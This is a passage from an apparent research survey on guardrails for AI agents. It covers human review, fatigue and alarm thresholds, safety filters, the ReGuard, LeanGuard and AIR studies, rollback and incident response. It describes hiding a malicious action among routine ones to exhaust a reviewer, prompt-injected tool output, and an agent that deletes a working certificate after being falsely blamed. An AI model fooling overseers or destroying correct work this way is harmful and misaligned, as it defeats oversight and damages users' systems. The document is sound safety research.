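Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the computer's two judgments fail independently. Without this assumption, the same response still prevents more accidents, because warning and action share the same two factors. But false alarms can become much more common. Suppose the road is clear, the driver is staying in lane, and each judgment is wrong 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, both judgments are wrong 0.25% of the time, which Inagaki and Sheridan treat as negligible. If dirt on a shared camera causes both errors, that figure could be as high as 5%, or twenty times higher. A guardrail for an AI agent runs the same risk if one language model judges both what the agent is trying to do and whether it is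 dangerous, because one misleading document could make both judgments wrong.

The model also assumes that the automatic action works every time the computer uses it. Without that assumption, the formula for automatic braking needs another factor, r, for the braking's reliability. Braking that works 90% of the time still prevents more accidents than a warning that succeeds 70% of the time, but braking that works 60% of the time does not. Automatic action therefore prevents more accidents only when it is more reliable than the person's response. That is a reasonable assumption for emergency braking, because engineers can test a single action thoroughly. It is much harder to justify for a guardrail that must choose among many possible replacements for an AI agent's action and may choose the wrong one.

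Some of the difficulty in the lane-change case disappears with AI agents. A car has to infer the driver's intention early, for example from glances at the mirror, and may get it wrong, whereas a guardrail between an agent and its tools receives the full proposed action before it runs. Failures to act are harder for a guardrail than for a car. A car can easily tell whether the driver is braking, but a guardrail must work out what the agent should have done, and the existing models that Feng and colleagues tested did this poorly.

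### Asking a person first

A person who answers in time may do better than either automatic response. In the simplest arrangement, the guardrail holds the action while it waits and leaves it blocked if no answer comes. Let a be the chance of an answer in time, g the chance that the person handles a genuine danger correctly, and k the cost of each question in attention and delay. If the person also recognises every false alarm:

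Loss from asking = T × H × [a × (1 − g) + (1 − a) × (1 − s)] + (T + F) × k + F × (1 − a) × c

In the original example, with g = 0.95 and k = 1, asking loses about 1,025 if the person answers 90% of questions in time, well below the 1,940 lost by correcting. If the person answers only half in time, asking loses about 2,055. Asking and correcting lose the same amount when about 54% of answers arrive in time. An office worker confirming a payment can easily exceed that rate, but a driver with two seconds before a collision can't.

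This calculation assumes the person is as careful on the two-hundredth question as on the first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who tires. The reviewer is perfectly reliable for a set number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. Turan combined this reviewer with a guardrail that scored 125 hand-labelled coding-agent actions, most of them chosen to be difficult.

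When the reviewer had a capacity of 25 reviews, sending every action for review let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only 64% of actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through, the lowest figure for that reviewer. Sending everything used up the reviewer's attention on harmless actions, which an attacker can exploit by hiding one malicious action among many routine ones. With 50 routine actions, this attack succeeded 40% of the time against a guardrail that sent 88% of them for review, and never against one that sent 26%.

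The result depends on a fatigue curve that Turan assumed without testing human reviewers. The real curve might be gentler, and people take breaks, but the assumption matters a great deal. Under the assumed curve, if one reviewer with a capacity of 25 faced all 293 alarms from the example in one sitting, average reliability would fall to about 32%. Asking the reviewer would then lose about 6,400, more than twice as much as refusing, even if 90% of the answers came in time.

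People may also disagree about what counts as a false alarm. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions while playing three different reviewers. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 safe and the "cautious" one only 45. Before estimating T and F, an organisation has to decide whose judgment defines them.

A guardrail should ask questions only when the answer is likely to matter. In an example from *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI agent sets up guest access on a smart lock. Asking only at the two risky decisions scores about +21, compared with about −18 for asking at every step and −32 for never asking. Those scores depend on the rewards and penalties chosen for the example, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly recommends matching human intervention to an action's risk and reversibility, and relaxing approval requirements only as an agent demonstrates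 reliability.

The guardrail can also act if no answer comes. A wearable defibrillator gives an electric shock when it detects a dangerously fast heart rhythm, unless the wearer presses a button to prevent it. In *Protected risk stratification with the wearable cardioverter-defibrillator*, a study of 781 patients, 22 wearers pressed the button to prevent shocks in 47 episodes. Ten patients received shocks they needed, and two received shocks they didn't. In about half of the 47 episodes, the wearer had a sustained fast rhythm from the heart's lower chambers, which the device is meant to treat, but was well enough to press the button.

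A defibrillator can treat a patient's silence as evidence of danger because the patient may have collapsed. An operator who doesn't answer a question about an AI agent may just be at lunch, so that silence isn't evidence of danger. Before making correction the default, a designer should use the earlier rule to check that correcting the action is better than leaving it blocked.

### How long to wait before correcting

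Waiting gives a monitor more information and can prevent false alarms, but the remedy may stop working in the meantime. Implantable defibrillators provide unusually good evidence on this trade-off because researchers have randomly assigned patients to different waiting times.

These devices sit under the skin and monitor the heart's rhythm. If it becomes dangerously fast, they can correct it with a short burst of rapid electrical pulses, called pacing, or a stronger shock. The dangerous rhythms start in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. Fast rhythms that start elsewhere can look similar but don't need this treatment.

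The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) summarises the main experiment, MADIT-RIT. Researchers randomly assigned 1,500 patients with no history of dangerous ventricular rhythms to one of three defibrillator settings. The device treated quickly on the conventional setting, left moderately fast rhythms untreated on the high-rate setting, and waited longer before treating on the delayed setting.

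| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 514 | 500 | 486 |
| Wait at 170–199 beats a minute | 2.5 seconds | No treatment | 60 seconds |
| Wait at 200 beats a minute or more | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 12 seconds, or 2.5 at 250 or more |
| Received needless treatment | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Received a needless shock | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| Received appropriate treatment | 22% | 9% | 6% |
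| Fainted | 4.5% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| Died | 6.6% | 3.2% | 4.3% |

Both new settings cut needless treatment by at least three quarters. They also cut appropriate treatment by more than half, yet patients fainted no more often. The conventional devices had probably been correcting many dangerous-looking rhythms that would have stopped on their own. *State of the art of ICD programming* describes an earlier trial in which 34% of the detected fast rhythms in one group ended during the roughly three seconds the device took to charge.

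The percentages correspond to about 34 deaths with the conventional setting, 16 with the high-rate setting and 21 with the delayed one. The high-rate setting lowered the rate of death by 55%, a statistically significant reduction (hazard ratio 0.45, 95% confidence interval 0.24–0.85). The delayed setting's hazard ratio was 0.56, but its interval of 0.30–1.02 narrowly includes 1, which would mean no effect. MADIT-RIT is therefore stronger evidence for a stricter definition of danger than for waiting longer, although both appeared to help.

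It is also unclear why fewer patients died. Most of the needless treatments that the new settings avoided were pacing, which seems less harmful than a shock. *Mortality reduction in relation to implantable cardioverter defibrillator programming* (Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues, 2014) found that patients who received needless treatment had 2.61 times the risk of death. Those who received appropriate shocks had 6.32 times the risk, and those who received only appropriate pacing had no detectable increase. Sicker hearts may cause both more treatments and more deaths, so these comparisons can't show that the treatments caused any deaths. The American College of Cardiology called the trial's results "hypothesis generating".

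Later trials mostly support longer waits. According to *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies*, combined analyses of randomised trials found that longer detection times reduced deaths without increasing fainting. De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno (2026), in *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?*, describe this cautious programming as the current standard. They cite the ADVANCE III trial, in which longer detection cut the rate of treatment by 37% without compromising safety.

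Waiting has nevertheless led to deaths. *Failure to Treat Life-Threatening Ventricular Tachyarrhythmias in Contemporary Implantable Cardioverter–Defibrillators* (Thøgersen, Larsen and colleagues, 2017) describes ten patients whose working devices failed to treat ventricular fibrillation in time. This rhythm stops the heart from pumping and is usually fatal without treatment. Five of the ten died of it untreated. Seven had settings that followed general guidelines but that no published trial had tested on their manufacturer's devices. In some of these cases, the higher threshold interacted badly with other features, such as a rule that ended an episode after a few missed beats. Only one of the ten had a threshold that a trial had validated for that make of device. That device gave a timely first shock but stopped treating the patient after the sixth.

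Ten cases can't show whether cautious settings cause more deaths than they prevent, and the randomised trials suggest that they don't. But trials of this size can miss rare failures, and so can routine records. *When ICDs Do Not Deliver* notes that hospitals rarely examine a defibrillator after its owner dies. When staff at one London hospital examined devices from 21 patients who had died, six of the devices had given no shock during a dangerous rhythm. That sample can't give the overall failure rate because it wasn't random.

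#### What waiting costs a guardrail

Waiting is worthwhile when it prevents more harm from needless corrections than it allows from genuine dangers. In the original example, suppose waiting ten seconds halves the false alarms from 198 to 99. That saves 99 × 5 = 495. The 95 genuine dangers put 9,500 at stake, so waiting is worthwhile only if it lowers r by less than about 5.2 percentage points, from 0.90 to no less than about 0.85. The case for waiting is stronger if some dangers end by themselves in that time.

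The robot experiments show how quickly r can fall. On one of the main tests, half of the 66 failed runs contained a point from which the scripted recovery would probably have worked. The last such point typically came at step 64, but the progress monitor raised its alarm at step 133 on average, which was usually too late for the recovery to work. Without the scripted recovery, the last chance to succeed typically passed well before the robot dropped anything, so a monitor triggered only by visible mistakes would have missed it.

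A guardrail that corrects can wait longer than one that only warns. Inagaki and Sheridan note that a late warning leaves the driver less time to understand it and respond. Automatic brakes don't need that time, so they can wait until the danger is clearer. A guardrail that does both can warn early, when a false alarm does little harm, and correct later if the danger remains.

Before an AI agent's action runs, the guardrail can usually block it immediately and take more time to work out a correction. Meanwhile, the user may clear up a false alarm by explaining what they meant. Waiting is riskier after the action has run. For example, a payment to the wrong account doesn't come back on its own, and a leaked password stays usable until someone cancels it.

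## Correcting an action before it runs

If a guardrail corrects an action before it runs, there is nothing to roll back, but the guardrail has to detect the danger while it can still be prevented. Control engineers have long built such guardrails for vehicles and robots, and researchers are now adapting their designs to AI agents.

### From halting a program to editing it

Computer security researchers were the first to work out what a guardrail gains by changing actions as well as stopping them. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program one step at a time and terminate it when the next step would break a rule. Such a monitor has a record of past steps but no information about future ones, so it can enforce only rules that prohibit some particular bad event. For example, it can enforce "Send no messages after reading a file" but not "Every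 customer who pays eventually gets the goods", because an unfulfilled order may still be fulfilled later.

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) showed that the difference between halting a program and substituting an acceptable step for a forbidden one can matter, though Schneider had called the substitution "not materially different" in a footnote. The paper compared monitors that can only halt a program with monitors that can also drop single actions, insert new ones, or do both. A good monitor must be *sound*, meaning that its output obeys the rule, and *transparent*, meaning that a program that already obeys the rule behaves as it did before.

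In one example, programs acquire a shared resource, use it up to twice and release it. Administrators then cut the limit to one use. A monitor that halts a program at its second use leaves the resource locked, because the program never releases it. A monitor that drops the second use lets the program continue and release the resource. A monitor that can insert actions releases the resource itself and then halts the program.

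Schneider's footnote still holds if programs can perform any actions in any order and the monitor must pass on each good action before it receives the next. Under these strict conditions, all of these monitors can enforce exactly the same rules. Editing helps when the monitor has extra information about what programs will do or which sequences of actions are equivalent. In practice, as Ligatti and colleagues point out, a monitor can't insert an action that needs a password it doesn't have or one that takes too long to compute.

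*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) applied this approach to agents that learn by trial and error. Its guardrail, called a *shield*, can either give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, or replace the agent's choice afterward, only if that choice is unsafe. Most guardrails for AI agents act after the agent proposes something, but *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) acts beforehand by removing tools that could lead to disaster.

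### What a safety filter computes

A *safety filter* consists of a monitor, a fallback policy and a switching rule. The monitor's task is the hardest. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes the basic problem in control engineering as actions that break no rule now but make failure unavoidable. For example, a car travelling at 100 km/h ten metres from a wall has not crashed yet, but it can no longer stop in time. The monitor therefore has to work out whether anyone could still prevent harm after the proposed action.

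The *safe set* contains every state from which some way of acting avoids failure for good. To find it, Pandya and colleagues start with a *margin*, which measures how far the system is from failure and turns negative once it has failed. For a car the margin could be the distance to the nearest obstacle, and for a shopping agent the money left in the budget. The *safety value function* then gives the best worst-case margin still attainable. Imagine every possible way of acting from now on, note how close each one comes to failure, and take the best of those results:

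V(z) = max over policies π of [ min over times t ≥ 0 of ℓ(sₜ) ]

Safe set = all z for which V(z) ≥ 0

Here z is the agent's picture of the situation, which for a language model is the text it has received. The true state at time t is sₜ, and ℓ is the margin. If V is 3 metres, the best possible driving keeps the car at least 3 metres from every obstacle. If V is negative, even the best driving ends in a crash.

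A similar formula scores a single action a, where s′ and z′ are the state and the agent's picture of it afterwards:

Q(z, a) = min{ ℓ(s′), V(z′) }

Q is the smaller of the margin just after the action and the best margin attainable from then on. If the action's outcome is uncertain, V(z′) becomes an average over the possible outcomes. All three parts of the filter use Q. The monitor calculates Q for the agent's proposed action, the fallback policy picks the action with the highest Q, and the switching rule lets the agent's action through if its Q is above zero. In theory, this filter gives the agent as much freedom as possible while keeping it safe.

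*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists what real filters need besides the formula: a well-justified estimate of where recovery is possible, enough lead time to sense the danger and switch, and a rule for returning control without constantly switching back and forth.

Another design avoids the sudden switch. A *control barrier function* limits how fast a system may approach the edge of the safe set, and the filter picks the permitted command closest to the one proposed. *Safety with Agency* (2025) draws on this method in a filter for motor racing that changes the driver's inputs as little as possible. The method suits steering, where a command can be made slightly weaker or stronger, but it is less clear how to make a similar small correction to a bank transfer.

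### When a shopping cart becomes unrecoverable

Suppose a shopping agent has filled a cart with nine items at $10 each, and the user's budget is $50. The agent can remove one item per step, and the shop checks out automatically when the steps run out. The cart may be over budget while the agent is still editing it, so only the margin at checkout counts. With n steps left, the lowest possible total is 90 − 10n dollars, which gives:

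V = 50 − (90 − 10n) = 10n − 40

| Steps left with $90 in the cart | Lowest possible total at checkout | V |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $40 | +10 |
| 4 | $50 | 0 |
| 3 | $60 | −10 |
| 2 | $70 | −20 |
| 1 | $80 | −30 |

With five steps left, the agent can still use one to read a product review. With four left, it has to remove an item at every step. If it reads a review instead, three steps remain and the order will cost at least $60.

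Reading a review is harmless in itself, so a monitor that checks only the next action allows it. It raises an alarm at the last step, when an overpriced order is about to go through and there is time to remove only one item. A monitor that uses V scores the review −10 with four steps left, and the filter removes an item instead. Pandya and colleagues' switching rule would act one step sooner, because it requires a score above zero.

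Refusing the review would not be enough, because the step would pass with nine items still in the cart.

### Training a guardrail to recover

No simple formula gives V for a car on an obstacle course or a cart full of differently priced goods. Pandya and colleagues' guardrail, ReGuard, learns it by trial and error. They started with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, and trained it in simulators that reported the margin after each action. The model reads a description of the situation and gives a score to each possible next piece of text. Training adjusts those scores until they approximate Q. Standard learning methods can't be relied on to settle on an answer with the formula above, so the researchers used a version that gives a little extra weight to the immediate margin:

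Q(z, a) = (1 − γ) × ℓ(s′) + γ × min{ ℓ(s′), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) }, with γ = 0.99

Nobody had to label actions as safe or unsafe, because the simulator supplied their consequences. Training took 66 hours on one graphics card for driving and 150 hours for shopping.

In the driving test, a car travels down a track at a constant 10 metres per second, past two obstacles. Every half second the model chooses to steer left, steer right or go straight. For this task the training also took account of whether the car reached the far end. The researchers first had each model drive the whole way by itself:

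| Driver | Reached the end safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Small network given the simulator's exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Same language model, trained on another AI model's safety judgments | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard came within eight percentage points of the "privileged" network in the top row, which received the exact state instead of having to interpret text. Its lead over GPT-5 and GPT-4o is less informative because both are older models with no training for this task, and GPT-5 ran with almost no reasoning.

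#### Guarding other drivers

The researchers then let three Llama models of different sizes drive, with ReGuard taking over only when its monitor classified an action as unsafe. They compared ReGuard with a guard based on Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. They had trained this guard on 200,000 examples to predict whether the next action would cause a crash, and it could only respond by stopping the run.

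ReGuard produced the highest success rate with all three drivers. The guard that only stopped the car had the lowest failure rate because it ended runs just before a crash. However, no more cars reached the end with it than without a guard.

Pandya and colleagues also paired the next-action monitor with a good fallback policy, which had reached the end in 81.9% of runs when it drove by itself. The success rate still did not improve substantially, because the monitor handed over control too late for even a good policy to steer clear. A designer who combines a monitor and a fallback policy from different suppliers therefore has to check that the alarm comes early enough for that fallback policy to work.

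#### A monitor that overrates its own driver

ReGuard's monitor also often passes actions that its fallback policy can't recover from. The researchers let proposed actions run, had the fallback policy take over, and compared the outcome with the monitor's prediction. When the fallback policy kept the car safe, the monitor had predicted this 99% of the time. When the fallback policy failed, the monitor had wrongly passed the action as recoverable 44% of the time (a true-negative rate of 0.56).

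The monitor was almost perfect at predicting whether the privileged driver could still avoid failure, with an F1 score of 0.99 out of 1. But ReGuard doesn't drive as well as the privileged driver, so the monitor can classify a situation as recoverable when ReGuard can no longer avoid failure.

The rule that compares correction with refusal therefore needs an estimate of r, the chance that correcting prevents the harm, from trials of the actual fallback policy, because the monitor's own scores would overstate it. A designer could also raise the threshold so that the guardrail intervenes while some margin remains. That would cause more needless interventions, but some increase would be tolerable because ReGuard flagged only about 1% of the actions from which the best driver could have recovered. Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee of safety, though they note that statistical methods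 could add one after training.

#### Eight carts and a simulated driver

The shopping test set a $50 budget, allowed at most five removals before checkout, and used only eight starting carts. ReGuard kept seven carts within budget, compared with five for the same model before training. A difference of two carts is weak evidence that the training helped. GPT-4o also kept seven within budget with no special training, which suggests that a general model with a clear prompt may already be an adequate fallback policy for everyday tasks, and Pandya and colleagues say much the same.

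In the third setting, ReGuard advised a driver simulated by another language model. The driver reached the end in 44.9% of runs alone and 64.2% with ReGuard's advice, which came on 62.1% of steps. A second simulated driver, who listened only to urgent advice, improved from 26.4% to 41.6%. The researchers had told ReGuard which way to steer, so it only had to persuade the driver to accept a correction, not find it. Real drivers may also respond differently from simulated ones.

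### Tests that left no room to stop

Both main tests largely rule out a safe stop. The car moves at a fixed speed, so the model can only steer, and the shop checks out at a set time whatever the guardrail does. This design puts s, the earlier rule's term for the chance that stopping prevents the harm, close to zero, so a fallback policy that works fairly often is bound to look better than refusal. Real cars have brakes, and most real shops wait until someone presses the checkout button. A guardrail there could protect the budget by refusing to press it, without looking ahead.

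Pandya and colleagues had good reasons for choosing the driving task, which is a standard test in control engineering and let them compute a near-ideal answer for comparison. They say they are not proposing that language models drive cars. They argue that a moving vehicle can't simply stop when a crash is imminent. That is true when the crash is half a second away, but a monitor that looks far enough ahead to steer around an obstacle may also look far enough ahead to brake. The experiments include no guard that looks ahead and stops early, so they can't show how much of ReGuard's advantage comes from foresight and how much from correction.

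Which guard is better also depends on the scoring, which counted a run that the stop-only guard ended as neither a success nor a failure. If an unfinished trip does little harm and a crash does a great deal, the guard with the lowest failure rate is better, provided the car can stop.

The driving results are therefore good evidence that a small model can learn to foresee failure and steer away from it when stopping is impossible. They are also good evidence that a monitor needs to look beyond the next action. They don't compare correction with refusal in a task that allows both, although most designers face that choice. Some agent tasks resemble the shop with its fixed checkout. An auction closes at noon, a free trial turns into a paid subscription at midnight, and a bank processes whatever payroll file it has at five o'clock.

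Even for such tasks, ReGuard's method needs a reliable simulator of consequences, which Pandya and colleagues acknowledge many fields lack. It also needs a fixed definition of failure. Collisions and budgets are easy to express as a margin, but other harms are not. Ramnauth and colleagues apply ideas from robotics to conversations in therapy and schools, where harm can build up over many replies that each seem acceptable. In their framework, a second model checks each reply and can filter it, request a new one or redirect the conversation. They don't claim absolute guarantees, because the system can't determine the state of the interaction with certainty and social norms are hard to turn into rules.

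### Sending the action back to the agent

A simpler method needs no fallback policy. The guardrail blocks the action, sends the agent the reason, and lets it propose another. Unlike MAS-Guard's reflection verdict, this method prevents the flagged action from running. Two benchmarks from 2026 tested it with at most two retries and got very different results.

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) studies agents that operate a desktop computer. It adds a hidden hazard to each of a set of ordinary tasks that the agent could already complete. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history from a browser that also holds other history, which the agent should leave alone. An agent that deletes all the history has completed the task unsafely.

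Without a guardrail, the agent completed 28 of 45 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With one, it completed 28 safely and 15 unsafely, and the guardrail halted the other two. The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe one, halted another unsafe run, and halted one run that would have been safe.

The low number of corrections is weak evidence of whether agents can use feedback, because the guardrail rarely detected the danger and so gave agents little feedback to act on. On a separate set of 324 actions labelled by people, the same guardrail was right 79.9% of the time, but it was right only half the time on actions from tasks with hidden hazards.

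*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports better results on 580 office and customer-service scenarios. Before each tool call, its guardrail checks whether the arguments are valid, whether the agent has skipped a necessary tool and whether the call is redundant. For example, it might catch an agent about to create a calendar event without checking for conflicts. If two retries don't fix the problem, the guardrail blocks the call and alerts a person. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, 30 of the 151 scenarios that had failed without the guardrail succeeded with it, and only two of the 429 that had succeeded without it failed.

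Relatively few of the errors the guardrail caught were dangerous. Most were mistakes in using tools, such as a missing customer number, which an agent can often fix as soon as someone points them out. The researchers also removed scenarios with more than one equally valid solution. In real work, a guardrail may block a sensible approach that differs from the expected one, so the rate of spoiled runs would probably be higher than the two in 429 reported here. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the scenarios, ran the guardrail and judged the results, although its judgments matched human ones in 56 of 60 sampled cases. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, which sells a platform for AI agents.

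Neither benchmark isolates the effect of the feedback, since a blocked agent might have tried something else anyway. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested that effect directly in *LeanGuard*, running five Qwen models as customer-service agents for a shop, an airline and a phone company. In some runs, the agent learned only that its call had not gone through. In others, it also learned which rule the call had broken and received a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange".

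| | Bare refusal | Refusal with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions refused | 620 | 526 |
| Refused actions that the agent later carried out properly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Agents with feedback repeated the same forbidden call less often and recovered significantly more often. The increase in completed tasks was small enough to be due to chance. Even with feedback, agents later carried out fewer than one in ten of the refused actions. This is partly the right outcome, because many of those actions were ones the agent should never have taken, such as cancelling a ticket that the airline's rules don't allow anyone to cancel.

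### Editing the agent's own call

Sankar and colleagues also tried to correct refused calls without the agent's help. They wrote the companies' policies in Lean, a language for writing programs together with proofs that a computer can check. LeanGuard tests every proposed tool call against these rules and refuses any call they don't permit. The agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls without LeanGuard and none with it.

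When LeanGuard refuses a call, a search can look for a similar call that the rules would allow:

1. It draws up a limited list of edits, such as a smaller amount or a different payment method.
2. It discards edits that don't meet a written condition for preserving what the user wanted.
3. It tries to prove that the policy permits one of the remaining calls, and returns that call together with the proof.

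Suppose an agent has spent $60 of a $100 limit and proposes spending another $70. If the task allows a smaller purchase, the search can reduce the amount to $40. This resembles the barrier filter for a racing car, which picks a permitted command close to the driver's.

In 252 of the 1,613 replayed refusals, the problem was a value in the call, which an edit could in principle fix. The others needed an earlier step, the customer's approval, a different tool or no call at all. The search found a provably permitted edit for 88 of the 252 (35%, or about 5% of all the refusals), in a median time of two milliseconds. Of the 88 edits, 64 sent a refund to the original payment method, and 18 charged a flight change to a card instead of a travel certificate.

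The search ran only after the tasks had ended, so no agent received an edited call. Some indirect evidence suggests the edits were useful. In 22 cases the agent later made the same change on its own, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. But agents that find the right fix may be doing better in general, or have easier tasks, so this doesn't show that supplying the edits would have helped the rest.

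The proofs cover only what someone has written into the policy. A person has to translate a company's rules into Lean correctly, and LeanGuard checks tool calls but not what the agent tells the customer. Strict rules can also block ordinary work. In a separate security test, agents were allowed to read records but not change them. The success rate of attacks that gave the agent malicious instructions directly fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

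Proving that an edit is permitted also doesn't prove that the user wants it. Charging a card instead of using a travel certificate may follow the airline's rules but still annoy a customer who wanted to use up the certificate. Likewise, if an edit search redirected the $100 transfer to Bob the son, it couldn't prove that the user meant him. Sending the transfer back to the agent with the reason for the refusal lets the agent reread the request or ask the user.

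## Repairing damage after an action has run

Some harmful actions get past every check, because the monitor misses them or because they look harmless until they run. A guardrail can still repair the damage, but this is harder than blocking the action, since the guardrail has to identify what has changed, and people or other programs may already have acted on the change.

### Containment, rollback and compensation

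*Containment* stops damage from spreading but doesn't reverse it. If an agent has posted a password online, the guardrail can revoke it. If the agent has installed malicious software, the guardrail can disconnect the machine from the network. An intruder keeps whatever they copied before the guardrail acted. Containment is often the fastest repair, and it is easy to reverse after a false alarm because someone can reconnect the machine.

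*Rollback* returns a system to a *checkpoint*, a copy of its state from before the damage. This erases everything that happened after the checkpoint, including valid work, so the later someone discovers the damage, the more valid work is lost. Suppose an agent puts the wrong price on 200 products in an online shop at 10:00 and someone notices at 10:40. Restoring the copy from just before 10:00 corrects the prices but erases the 350 orders customers placed in between.

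A *compensating action* counteracts one effect and leaves the rest alone. Resetting only the 200 prices keeps the orders, and refunding a payment doesn't affect the customer's other purchases. *POLAR* (2026) traces the use of compensation in AI agents to the "saga" pattern, which the computer scientists Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987. A saga divides a long task into steps and gives each step a compensating action. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. Compensation rarely restores the earlier situation exactly, since a customer refunded after three days, for example, has still gone without the money for that time.

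Many agent tasks need both methods, because a checkpoint covers only what the guardrail controls. *ACRFence* (2026) points out that restoring an agent's saved state does not undo its actions on outside services, so an agent that resumes from a checkpoint may make the same payment twice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends recording which outside effects have already happened. One system it describes, Planarian, saves the local state and records a compensating action for each remote change, which works only if such an action exists and succeeds. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's working text together with its files, because otherwise the agent might treat steps as finished after the rollback had erased them. *AgentRewind* also keeps a record of failed attempts so that the agent can try something else.

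Some effects cannot be undone, such as a stranger reading a medical record, the loss of a file that had no backup, or an injury. Even where repair is possible, few systems offer it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory and stored state in AI agents, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and methods for undoing outside effects such as payments were even rarer.

### Incident response for AI agents

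Computer security teams have standard procedures for the hours after a break-in. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, adapted these procedures to AI agents. Like AgentSpec, AIR uses rules with a trigger, a check and a response, but it applies them after each step has run. In one rule, the danger is that an agent copies a sensitive file into an unprotected folder:

1. The agent runs some code, which triggers the rule.
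2. The agent inspects its environment and judges whether a sensitive file is now in an unprotected folder.
3. If so, it follows the remedy in the rule. It deletes the copy and confirms that no other sensitive files are exposed.
4. It ends the original task, because the incident has already compromised it.
5. It writes a new rule that will block similar plans in future.

The researchers tested AIR on three kinds of agent, all running on GPT-5, and judged the results by hand. Adding up their results by category gives these totals:

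| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 567 | 542 | 122 |
| Does household tasks in a simulator | 143 | 143 | 134 |
| Uses a web browser | 47 | 44 | 43 |

The coding agent's 122 repairs covered every incident that the researchers considered repairable, but those incidents came from only seven of the 25 categories. In the other 18, which included posting, reading and deleting sensitive files, AIR could only write a rule to prevent a repeat. Some of these exclusions are debatable, since a programmer can usually rewrite a faulty line of code, but most of the coding incidents got no repair.

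AIR raised no false alarms on 50 safe household tasks or 35 safe browser tasks. This is encouraging but weak evidence that false alarms are rare, because a guardrail that wrongly flagged 2% of safe tasks would have more than a one-in-three chance of flagging none of 50. The browser agent also failed 27 of its 35 safe tasks for reasons unrelated to AIR, so many of those runs don't show how AIR behaves during normal work.

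For the coding agent, detecting an incident took about 7 seconds on average, and repairing it took another 10.5. A program could send a copied file elsewhere in that time. The checks also made safe household and browser tasks take 40–44% longer.

These results came from rules that people had written for the hazards in each test. When GPT-5 wrote the rules, detection fell to between 85% and 96%, and some of the remedies were impossible, such as restoring a deleted file. Xiao and colleagues therefore want people to check such rules before use.

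#### A separate agent for repairs

In AIR, the agent that took the action also decides whether it caused damage and carries out any repair. If the agent misunderstood the situation the first time, it may do so again. *S³* (Xiao, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives these jobs to a separate guard agent with its own access to the tools.

The guard agent checks each stage of the main agent's work, from the user's request to the results that tools return. When it finds a problem, its recovery module tries to remove the cause so the task can continue. For example, it can delete a malicious instruction from a tool's output before the main agent reads it. If harm has already happened, the module follows predefined remedies much like AIR's. If water meant for a plant lands on an electrical appliance, for instance, the guard agent turns the appliance off and removes the water.

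The researchers tested this in a simulated home. In one set of tasks, the main agent made a safe plan and chose a safe tool, but they created a hazard by changing the surroundings while the tool ran.

| Guardrail | Hazard succeeded | Chore finished and hazard prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 0% |
| AgentSpec's rules | 97.8% | 0% |
| S³, blocking only | 100% | 0% |
| AIR's rules | 0% | 100% |
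| Full S³ | 0% | 100% |

The blocking version detected every hazard but prevented none because the actions had already run. AIR's rules alone did as well as the full system here, so the improvement came from having a remedy rather than from the extra checks at other stages. The researchers acknowledge that the perfect scores also depend on rules that closely matched the benchmark's hazards.

A single task may also need repeated repairs. After each recovery, S³ tells the main agent to skip the dangerous part of the task and not to retry it with different wording. In tests where a hidden instruction kept producing dangerous plans, removing this advice raised the average number of recoveries per task from 1.0 to 7.8.

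### Repairing work that was never broken

A repair made after a false alarm can destroy good work. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, measured how often AI agents do this when wrongly blamed for a fault. Their benchmark, CAVE-Bench, has 365 tasks. Each scored run starts from work that the researchers have verified as correct, done by either the agent or someone before it. The agent then sees a false claim, in a message, a document or its own notes, that this work caused a later problem.

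The workspace contains evidence supporting the work, but the facts that would settle the matter are somewhere the agent can't look. It should therefore leave the work alone and ask for the missing information. The main measures are:

- The *false confession rate* is the share of runs in which the agent at least partly accepts the blame.
- *Evidence-recognition failure* scores how far the agent neglects the evidence supporting the work, from 0 for full use of it to 100.
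- *Replayed harm* is the average share of later events that fail because of what the agent did. The researchers replay the same events on the final state of every run.
- The *over-correction rate* is the share of runs in which at least one of those events fails.

In one task, a manager blames a website's security certificate for a fault. The replay attempts 60 secure connections to the site, which all succeed with the certificate in place and all fail without it. GPT-5.6-Sol removed the certificate even though it had written that there was no replacement and that removing it would disable secure connections.

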